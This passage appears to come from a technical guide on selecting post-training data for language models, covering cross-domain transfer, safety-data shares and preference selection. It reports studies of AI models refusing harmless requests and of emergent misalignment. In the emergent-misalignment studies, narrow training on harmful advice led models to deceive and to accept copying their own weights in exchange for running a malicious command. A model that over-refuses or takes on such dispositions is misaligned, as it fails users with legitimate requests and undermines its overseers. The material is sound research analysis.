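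Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got the most favourable result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, where they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on maths or code, starting from both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training, and repeated the maths run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. All the runs below used GRPO, and the figures are changes in percentage points.

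| Experiment | Starting model | Trained on | Change in that domain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3 14B, base | Maths | +27.4 | Science +15.1, code +10.9, instruction following +0.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, base | Maths | +25.7 | Science +9.0, logic +9.0, puzzles +3.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, base | Maths | +19.6 | Code −6.9, puzzles +15.0 |
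| Li and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | Maths | +3.6 | Code −7.1, puzzles +6.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, base | Code | +2.6 | Maths −5.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | Code | +5.6 | Maths +3.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B | Maths | +3.1 | Code and knowledge tasks together −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | Maths | +6.5 | Code and knowledge tasks together +1.4 |

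The large gains from base models are hard to interpret. The average score on Huan and colleagues' four tests of reasoning outside maths rose from 30.2 to 51.0, but about two-thirds of the increase came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A base model can score that low partly because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Yang and colleagues found that training on logic puzzles alone raised their model's maths score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as training on maths did. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning bringing out skills the model already had, whatever the subject of the prompts.

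The same explanation fits the skills that do not improve with training on other tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, logic training raised the logic score by 76.6 points, while maths training raised it by 9.0. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Maths, code and science improved after training on other domains, but logic, predicting a program's output and reading tables needed their own training. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the pretraining data, which contains a lot of maths, code and science and much less of the rest.

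Hu and colleagues' experiments are closer to the situation of a developer who already has a capable model. Training their 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths also improved its coding, but lowered its performance on knowledge-heavy tasks such as medical and legal questions. Training on code lowered performance on those tasks too. They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the training domains and fell by 3.2 outside them. The change outside ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

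Maths training helped coding in two of these experiments, but Li and colleagues found that it hurt coding, and answer formats may explain some of the disagreement. When they trained the base model on maths, its score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on one coding test, HumanEval, but fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on another, MBPP. A real loss of coding ability should have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues also found that, after code training, the base model often answered other tasks in formats that the scoring program could not read.

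*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports provable bounds on accuracy for four domains. Maths was the only training domain that improved the bound on every other domain, by up to 25.9 points over the base model. Training on the other domains had no effect on some domains or made them worse. If the goal is broad reasoning, maths looks like the best task family to concentrate the labels on.

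The training method also affects how much a narrow prompt set harms a model's other skills. Huan and colleagues used the same maths problems for SFT, training the model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Its score on IFEval, the test of precise constraints, fell from 69.2 to 42.3, whereas the score after reinforcement learning was 70.0. On this evidence, a developer who concentrates on one task family risks more damage to other skills with SFT than with reinforcement learning. These tests measure skills, so they can't show whether a model trained on maths will refuse harmful requests or behave honestly.

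### Preference tuning outside its training domain

What people prefer can vary between domains even when the task stays the same. A good summary of a Reddit post may be chatty, while a news summary should be formal. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another, using three pairs of domains:

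- summaries of Reddit posts, then of news articles
- answers to engineering questions, then to cooking questions
- safe answers to requests about cybercrime, then about violence and physical harm

They started from base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B and compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO uses labels that mark single answers as good or bad. ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. For summaries, a language model judged whether each output was better than a human-written reference. The table shows how often it preferred Llama's summaries.

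| Training | Reddit wins (%) | News wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then PPO, on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, on news pairs built with a teacher model | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Karouzos and colleagues measure generalization by the gap between the win rates on Reddit and news. The gap is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, and they conclude that DPO specialises too much. But the two methods do almost equally well on news, and DPO's gap is larger because it does much better on Reddit. A developer comparing the four win rates would choose DPO. Training on Reddit preferences also made the news summaries far better than the untrained model's, so the gap here means that training could have improved them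 more, not that it harmed them.

In the safety tests, training on one type of harm sometimes made the model less safe on another. ORPO training on cybercrime pairs raised Olmo 3's share of safe answers on cybercrime from 35.9% to about 47%, but lowered its share on violence from 48.2% to about 42%. Not every method caused this drop. After KTO training on cybercrime data without SFT first, 76.5% of the same model's answers on violence were safe.

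The win rates on cooking questions suggested almost no loss from training on engineering, partly because the judge had not been told to penalise answers in the wrong style for the domain. The trained model tended to answer like an engineer, explaining the vegetables under a roast turkey as a way to manage fat and smoke. When the researchers told the judge to penalise such answers, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

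The last two rows of the table are the most useful for a developer with few labels. Adding news summaries to SFT raised DPO's win rate on news by about 10 points, without any preference labels for news. The researchers also tried pseudo-labelling, which treats a larger model's answer as the better one and the original human answer as the worse one. Pseudo-labelling news articles gave a win rate of 78.5% on news, and using a tenth of the data gave 77.1%. The same procedure on Reddit posts gave only 62.9% on news, so most of the benefit came from using data from the target domain rather than from the larger model.

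Pseudo-labelling can make summaries formulaic, which win rates don't show. About 10% of the resulting summaries opened with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human references. Even so, a developer could reasonably concentrate expensive human labels on one domain and cover the others with demonstrations or a small number of model-generated pairs.

### Narrow training that spreads bad behaviour

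Besides failing to improve or keep a skill, a model trained on a narrow task can start to behave badly on unrelated matters. Betley and colleagues found this when they trained models to write insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model can fit the training examples in two ways. It could learn to write insecure code when asked for code, or it could take on the character of an assistant that doesn't mind harming people, which would affect its behavior on every other subject too.

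In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron 3 model. They first trained it with SFT on 18,447 conversations in which people asked for medical, financial or extreme-sports advice and got harmful answers. They then tested it on new requests for advice and on six sets of unrelated questions and scenarios, which covered its goals, its willingness to deceive and an offer to copy its own weights in exchange for running a malicious command. In one baseline, 49% of the advice and 41% of the responses on the unrelated tests were misaligned.

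Another experiment used reinforcement learning on about 15,400 of the same questions. The model wrote its own answers instead of imitating harmful ones, a language model rated how dangerous they were, and GRPO rewarded the dangerous ones. Without any countermeasure, misalignment rose almost to its maximum on both the advice questions and the unrelated tests. Runs varied widely in when during training the misalignment appeared.

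The reward made the training in this experiment dangerous, even though the prompts were harmless. One prompt asks for tips on making a first skydive less intimidating, and it could just as well appear in a dataset that rewards careful advice. A concentrated set therefore carries little risk of this kind if the reward is sound, but a consistent flaw in the reward could affect much more than the task being trained. Checkable answers don't remove this risk, because a program can pass its unit tests and still have a security hole.

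O'Brien and colleagues' results only partly support the conclusion that narrow training on good behaviour would spread just as widely. They do show that narrow training can spread harmless features far beyond the training task. When the harmful answers were in German or Shakespearean English, the style carried over to unrelated questions. When the reward also covered formatting instructions, the model became better at following them on unrelated questions too. At least one narrow dataset of ethical advice has also transferred well.

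But a writing style is much simpler than a disposition to act well, and good behaviour may give the model less to learn from. Assistants rarely give dangerous medical advice, so examples of it are strong evidence of a change of character. An ordinary assistant would give careful medical advice anyway, and so would many other characters, including one that is careful only about medicine. There is also less room to improve. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models gave misaligned responses on only 2% of the unrelated tests before it was trained on risky advice.

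When prompts look alike, a model may also tie what it learns to their format. In the runs that rewarded dangerous advice together with formatting instructions, misalignment became partly tied to the format, and adding such instructions to unrelated test questions made misalignment more common. Similarly, a model that learned to report failed tests honestly from almost entirely coding prompts might do so only when the request looks like a coding task.

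## Reserving a share of the labels for requests to refuse

A set concentrated on coding contains almost no requests that an assistant should refuse, and a diverse set may contain only a few. If 1% of users' requests are harmful, 10,000 comparisons drawn at random will include about 100 of them, spread across topics from fraud to weapons. The safety-hedged set described earlier reserves 1,000 places for such requests. It gives extra labels to a rare kind of prompt, as Das and colleagues' algorithm did with the odd prompt in their example, but the developer decides in advance which rare prompts matter.

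Developers can't rely on ordinary labels to teach refusal, because most of those labels reward an answer for doing what the user asked. This is how Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model came to prefer harmful answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about SFT in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to get harmful content from it, unless the developer has deliberately added safety data. They gave 50 malicious instructions to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, then read its responses and found 44 of them unsafe.

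Some general datasets include refusals by accident. Guanaco, a model trained on conversations from the Open Assistant project, gave 24 unsafe responses out of 50, and Bianchi and colleagues infer that those conversations included some safety data. A developer who relies on accidental refusals doesn't know which harms they cover.

### A few hundred examples

To measure how much safety data a model needs, Bianchi and colleagues started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using SFT with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed.

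Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, between 2% and 5% of the training set, reduced it substantially. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.2% with no safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, and the differences were within the margin of error.

A model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The safety examples made up about 9% of the training set, close to the 10% reserved in the safety-hedged set.

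The safety gains also depended on how the training prompts were phrased. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. The tests used direct requests, and Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to still get past the training.

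Meta ran a larger version of this experiment for Llama 2. Its researchers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They described this as a test of the RLHF stage, but they fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs, which looks more like SFT. As the safety data increased, the average score from Meta's safety reward model rose markedly and the worst scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

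False refusals also increased. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. These refusals would barely change an average helpfulness score, because ordinary prompts rarely look harmful.

The right share also depends on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data in its SFT mix than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. Balancing safety against false refusals was also harder with the smaller model. Similarly, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models to reflect on safety before answering reduced false refusals more in the larger models of the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families.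 A developer who chooses the share through trials on a small model may therefore reserve too much for a large one.

Adding more refusals to the training data can keep doing harm long after it stops helping. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned with different numbers of bare refusals. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions.

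| Refusal examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% |

Adding examples beyond the first 256 could barely improve results on this test, but it led the model to refuse two-thirds of the harmless prompts it had still been answering. Training on responses that gave only the reason for declining avoided most of these added refusals. Harder attacks might have shown some further benefit, but a developer who adds refusals just to be safe could make the model much less helpful for little gain in safety.

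### Safety data that makes a model less safe

Developers also add safety examples when they train a model on a new task, so that it keeps refusing harmful requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DataRx* on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used SFT with LoRA on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in all. The safety examples came from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

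| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Training Llama 3 on fewer than a hundred random examples from Aegis cut its attack success rate by more than half, while training it on the same number from BeaverTails almost tripled the rate. The researchers attribute the increase to noisy data. Some of the answers in BeaverTails go along with the harmful request. One starts to offer advice in response to a question about slipping an insect into somebody's food, which Llama 3 had refused to answer before training. Training on such pairs teaches the model to comply, the same danger raised earlier about labelling harmful requests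 for helpfulness.

Keeping only refusals solves part of the problem. Another method in the comparison kept only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm. With BeaverTails, it gave Llama 3 an attack success rate of 27.9%, much lower than with random selection but still higher than with no safety data. With Aegis, the rate was 6.0%, slightly lower than with random selection.

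The DataRx method looks for requests that the model currently handles badly.

1. Average the model's internal representations of 100 refusals and, separately, of 100 harmful answers.
2. Score an answer by how much closer its representation is to the average refusal than to the average harmful answer.
3. For each candidate prompt, score both the dataset's answer and the model's own answer.
4. Keep the prompts for which the dataset's score exceeds the model's by the most.

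For example, one prompt asked how to deface Mount Rushmore. The dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own chatty answer scored −0.10, a difference of 0.24, so the prompt ranked near the top. For a question about robbing the Louvre, both answers were refusals and the difference was −0.02, so the prompt ranked near the bottom. For the insect question, the difference was −0.27 because the dataset's answer was worse than the model's.

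In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of prompt choice by using the same one-sentence refusal as the answer to every prompt. They divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely. For all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely gave lower attack success rates than training on those already refused. A developer can therefore get more from the reserved share by first checking which harmful requests the model still answers.

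The researchers also varied the amount of safety data while training on maths problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests on XSTest. Adding more BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small number of Aegis examples helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the limited range of risks in the selected examples. The percentage of safety data is therefore a poor description of a training set, because 1% can make a model more or less safe depending on where the examples come from.

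### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, propose an explanation for false refusals. In one of their examples, a harmful request asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and begins with "Can you help me". Since the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate refusal with any of these features. Xue and colleagues call the harmless features refusal triggers.

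To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep the harmless content but remove the harmful intent. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They also made three increasingly distant paraphrases of each rewrite. If the explanation is right, a trained model should refuse the close rewrites more often than the distant ones.

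The training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which other developers had modified to remove its refusals, refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before SFT. After SFT with α = 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of the most distant paraphrases. With α = 1, when training included no harmless requests, it refused 100% of the rewrites and 96.4% of the most distant paraphrases. The α = 1 result is weak evidence about triggers, since a model trained only to refuse could refuse all requests. The decline with distance at α = 0.2 is better evidence. In a separate analysis of a Llama 2 model, the harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered, although this is only a correlation.

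If this is how false refusals arise, general training data will do little to prevent them, because it rarely contains the features that the model has linked to refusal. A more direct remedy is to pair those features with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers to training on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. They tried SFT and reinforcement learning, the latter with a rule-based reward that checked whether a response was harmful. The table gives results for the same Llama 3 model. Koala is a set of ordinary requests, and OR-Bench Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful.

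| Training | Koala refused | OR-Bench Hard refused | SORRY-Bench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| SFT with Alpaca | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| SFT with matched prompts | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 6.7% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with matched prompts | 4.4% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

The matched prompts led to far fewer false refusals with about one-ninetieth of the data, but the model also complied with more harmful requests. Under reinforcement learning, which is closer to RLHF, attacks succeeded three times as often as with Alpaca. The model still refused more than half of the borderline prompts. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings false refusals below their original level, but after SFT this model refused more often than it had before on all five harmless test sets.

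How closely the SFT prompts match the triggers seems to matter. When the researchers used looser paraphrases of the triggers in SFT, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 55–60%, about the same as with Alpaca, and attack success fell to around 4%.

The comparison may exaggerate the weakness of general data. After SFT with Alpaca, Xue and colleagues' baseline refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, even though it had seen thousands of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Bianchi and colleagues' models, trained on a similar amount of Alpaca data and up to 2,000 safety examples, still answered general requests. The weighting or the starting model probably made Xue and colleagues' baseline unusually prone to refuse. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss polite evasions.

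### Contrast examples

If a reserved share contains only harmful requests, the model never has to distinguish them from harmless requests that look similar. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that this caused their models' exaggerated refusals. Meta included borderline prompts with helpful answers in Llama 3's safety data. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 15,000 such prompts for training and 1,100 for testing, across 44 categories of harm.

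The procedure starts by extracting people, places, objects and concepts from existing harmful prompts. One language model then uses them to write a harmless request that sounds as dangerous as possible, and another judges whether the request is really unsafe. A request stays in the set only if at least one of several test models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. The answers describe both the safe and the unsafe readings, help with the safe one, and explain what would be dangerous about the other.

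The researchers trained on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, a ratio of about 90 to 10. The FalseReject share consists of answers to harmless requests, so it serves a different purpose from the 1,000 refusals in the safety-hedged set. In one experiment, the general examples came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which already includes many safety prompts.

They trained base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify the answers. The score on harmless prompts is the share of answers that gave full help or careful partial help. The score on harmful prompts is the share that refused or gave safe partial help. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. OpenThoughts is a set of worked reasoning problems.

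| Training data | Harmless: OR-Bench Hard | Harmless: FalseReject test | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 44.6% | 57.4% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Tülu 3 and FalseReject | 64.7% | 98.8% | 100% | 95.6% |
| OpenThoughts | 98.3% | 97.3% | 17.1% | 32.9% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

With Tülu 3, the contrast examples reduced false refusals without making the model less safe. The improvement was 20 points on OR-Bench Hard and much larger on FalseReject's own test set, whose prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts. The OR-Bench Hard result is therefore a better guide to what a developer could expect on prompts from other sources.

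The OpenThoughts results are more surprising. After training on 1,300 additional prompts that were supposedly all harmless, the model went from handling 17% of AdvBench requests safely to handling all of them safely. It seems to have learned from the added prompts to consider possible misuse and withhold the dangerous part of an answer. The scoring favours this approach, because a model that gave careful partial help on every prompt would score 100% on both the harmful and the harmless sets, even if users with innocent questions wanted a complete answer. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model has good judgement about individual requests or is cautious about all of them.

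*FalseReject* also suggests that larger models don't always refuse more accurately. Among the published models it tested, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 78% of the harmless test prompts and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with only 56%. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't contradict Meta's finding about the safety share that each size needs. But it does suggest that the training recipe can matter more than size.

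### What a point of false refusals costs

Whether it is worth reserving a share of the labels for requests to refuse depends on how common harmful requests are, which test scores don't show. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and reserving the labels cuts its compliance with harmful requests from 15% to 5%. It then gives 100 fewer harmful answers, 50 instead of 150. If false refusals also rise by one percentage point, the assistant refuses another 990 of the 99,000 harmless requests.

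The ten-point improvement looks ten times as large as the one-point cost, but there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. On these numbers, the developer should accept the trade only if a harmful answer is at least 9.9 times as bad as a false refusal. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, the general formula is

false refusals per harmful answer prevented = (1 − p) × (rise in false refusals) / (p × fall in harmful compliance)

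Keeping the same two changes in rates and varying only the share of harmful requests gives very different results.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful answers prevented | Extra false refusals | False refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 99.9 |

A ratio of 10 or even 100 may be acceptable for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. It is harder to defend for minor harms, which are common in safety datasets. For example, one of Bianchi and colleagues' training examples teaches the model to refuse to list the worst insults. A developer who reserves a fixed number of labels for requests to refuse can improve the tradeoff by choosing requests where an error would be serious.

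The false refusals are unlikely to affect all users equally. If 2,000 of the 99,000 harmless requests are borderline and account for all 990 extra refusals, the assistant refuses about half of those borderline requests. Nurses asking about overdoses and network administrators asking about intrusions could find it almost useless, while most users notice no change. Evaluation therefore needs both the average false refusal rate on ordinary traffic and the rate on a borderline test set, along with some estimate of how often borderline requests arise.

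Suppose that adding matched or contrast examples limits the rise in false refusals to 0.2 points but leaves harmful compliance at 6% instead of 5%. The assistant now gives 90 fewer harmful answers and 198 more false refusals, or 2.2 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Compared with the first set, this one allows 10 more harmful answers but avoids 792 false refusals. That trade-off would be good for insults and possibly bad for weapons, so it may make sense to use different mixes for different kinds of harm.

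### Rewarding safe help

All of these calculations assume that the assistant either answers a request or refuses it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI dropped this assumption when it trained GPT-5. The paper first describes a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when asked in neutral language for calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously.

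Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that omits dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

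An ambiguous question about computer security illustrates this, using invented scores. Full working instructions for an attack might score h = 1.0 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1.0, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the weakness and how to fix it, without the attack, might score h = 0.6 and s = 1.0, for a reward of 0.6. The model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the safety policy allows. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so even when no part of a request is safe to fulfil, a refusal with a useful alternative gets a higher reward than a bare one.

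Under the new reward, the policy learns from a reserved prompt which details make an answer unsafe, because answers to the same prompt can differ by degrees. Refusal training instead requires the developer to decide whether the prompt calls for refusal, and treats every refusal of a harmful prompt as equally correct. Ambiguous prompts become especially useful under the new reward because they no longer have to be labeled "refuse" or "answer", which is awkward to do. The approach should also weaken refusal triggers, since the harmless parts of a request no longer appear only with refusals, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

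They compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made the model safer on ambiguous, dual-use requests and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Within the malicious group, it did slightly worse on requests for help with wrongdoing. The model's unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

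Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

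The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the average score for safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety information 2, so a model can gain a full point just by adding some advice to its refusals. That advice may be better for a user in distress, but it doesn't help someone carry out a harmful plan, nor should it. The human comparisons are stronger evidence because they include benign and dual-use requests.

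*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. To apply this approach, a developer with 1,000 reserved comparisons would choose prompts that allow a partly helpful answer and ask labellers to compare the answers for both safety and usefulness. OpenAI's experiment held the amount of safety training constant, so it doesn't show whether this approach would let the developer reserve fewer comparisons.

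## Choosing comparisons the model finds difficult

Besides choosing prompts by subject, developers can choose comparisons by how hard they are to rank. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about which ones to keep. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs that were hardest for a trained model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, discarded the hardest half. Both teams trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO and used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs labelled by language models. Both reported higher win rates than they got from training on all the pairs.

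### How much one label reveals

The Bradley–Terry formula offers some support to each side. At a true reward gap of 0.2, the worse answer wins 45% of labels. At a gap of 3, it wins about 5%. In the simplified setting that Das and colleagues used, where a reward is a weighted sum of features, the statistical information that one label gives about the weights is

information = p(1 − p) × |z|²

where p is the probability that the labeller picks the better answer and |z| is the length of the feature difference between the answers. For feature differences of equal length, only p(1 − p) matters. It is 0.248 for the near-tie and 0.045 for the clear pair, so a label on the near-tie carries over five times as much information.

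But a single label on the near-tie is almost a coin toss. A majority vote needs about 270 labels to have a 95% chance of picking the better answer in the near-tie, but only one in the clear pair. The extra information is useful when many labels bear on the same few features, because the errors then average out. A language model has billions of weights and is usually trained on one label per pair, so it may learn the errors in individual labels.

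The condition about equal length also matters. Two answers can nearly tie because they differ a lot in ways that cancel out, as when one is more accurate and the other much clearer, or because they are almost the same text. If the answers in a near-tie differ in the same way as those in the clear pair, but only a fifteenth as much, |z|² is 225 times smaller, and the clear pair's label carries about 41 times as much information as the near-tie's. A developer who wants informative near-ties should therefore look for answers that differ a lot.

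### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues measure difficulty with the implicit scores that DPO produces. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the implicit reward gap is

Δ = β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here π is a model already trained with DPO, π_ref is the same model before DPO, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The researchers computed Δ for every pair with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, sorted the pairs and kept the 10% with the lowest values. They then trained other models on that subset, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as a reward model and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model as a policy with DPO.

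They justify this by pointing out that DPO weights each pair by σ(−Δ). A tie gets a weight of 0.5 and a pair with a gap of 3 gets 0.05, so training on pairs the model already ranks confidently changes it little. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO win rate: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
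|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 19.4 | 18.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 17.9 |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth every time. Its advantage over the full dataset is less impressive, because the reward model did better with the full set on three of the four datasets. For DPO, even a random tenth had a higher win rate than the full set on three of the four. Some of the benefit of using only 10% of the data therefore came from training on less data, regardless of which pairs were chosen.

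Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed value of Δ, so their method first selects pairs where the selecting model prefers the rejected answer, rather than near-ties. If that model disagrees with at least 10% of the labels, its preference contradicts the label in every selected pair. Such disagreement is likely, given how often even InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another. The selected pairs could be ones the model has yet to learn or ones with wrong labels.

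A test of different subset sizes suggests that the hardest pairs include many bad ones. The reward model trained on the hardest 5% of SHP reached 62.8% accuracy, nearly eight points lower than with the hardest 10%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the successful Skywork subset had fewer than 8,000.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

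Calculating the implicit gap requires a labelled pair, so the method of Qi and colleagues saves training time but no labels. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, offer a measure that a developer can use before paying anyone to compare answers. The model writes n answers to a prompt, an existing reward model scores them, and the preference variance is

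PVar = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers and r is an answer's score. The question "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the answers hardly differ. A request for help hacking a computer has a high one, because some answers comply and others refuse.

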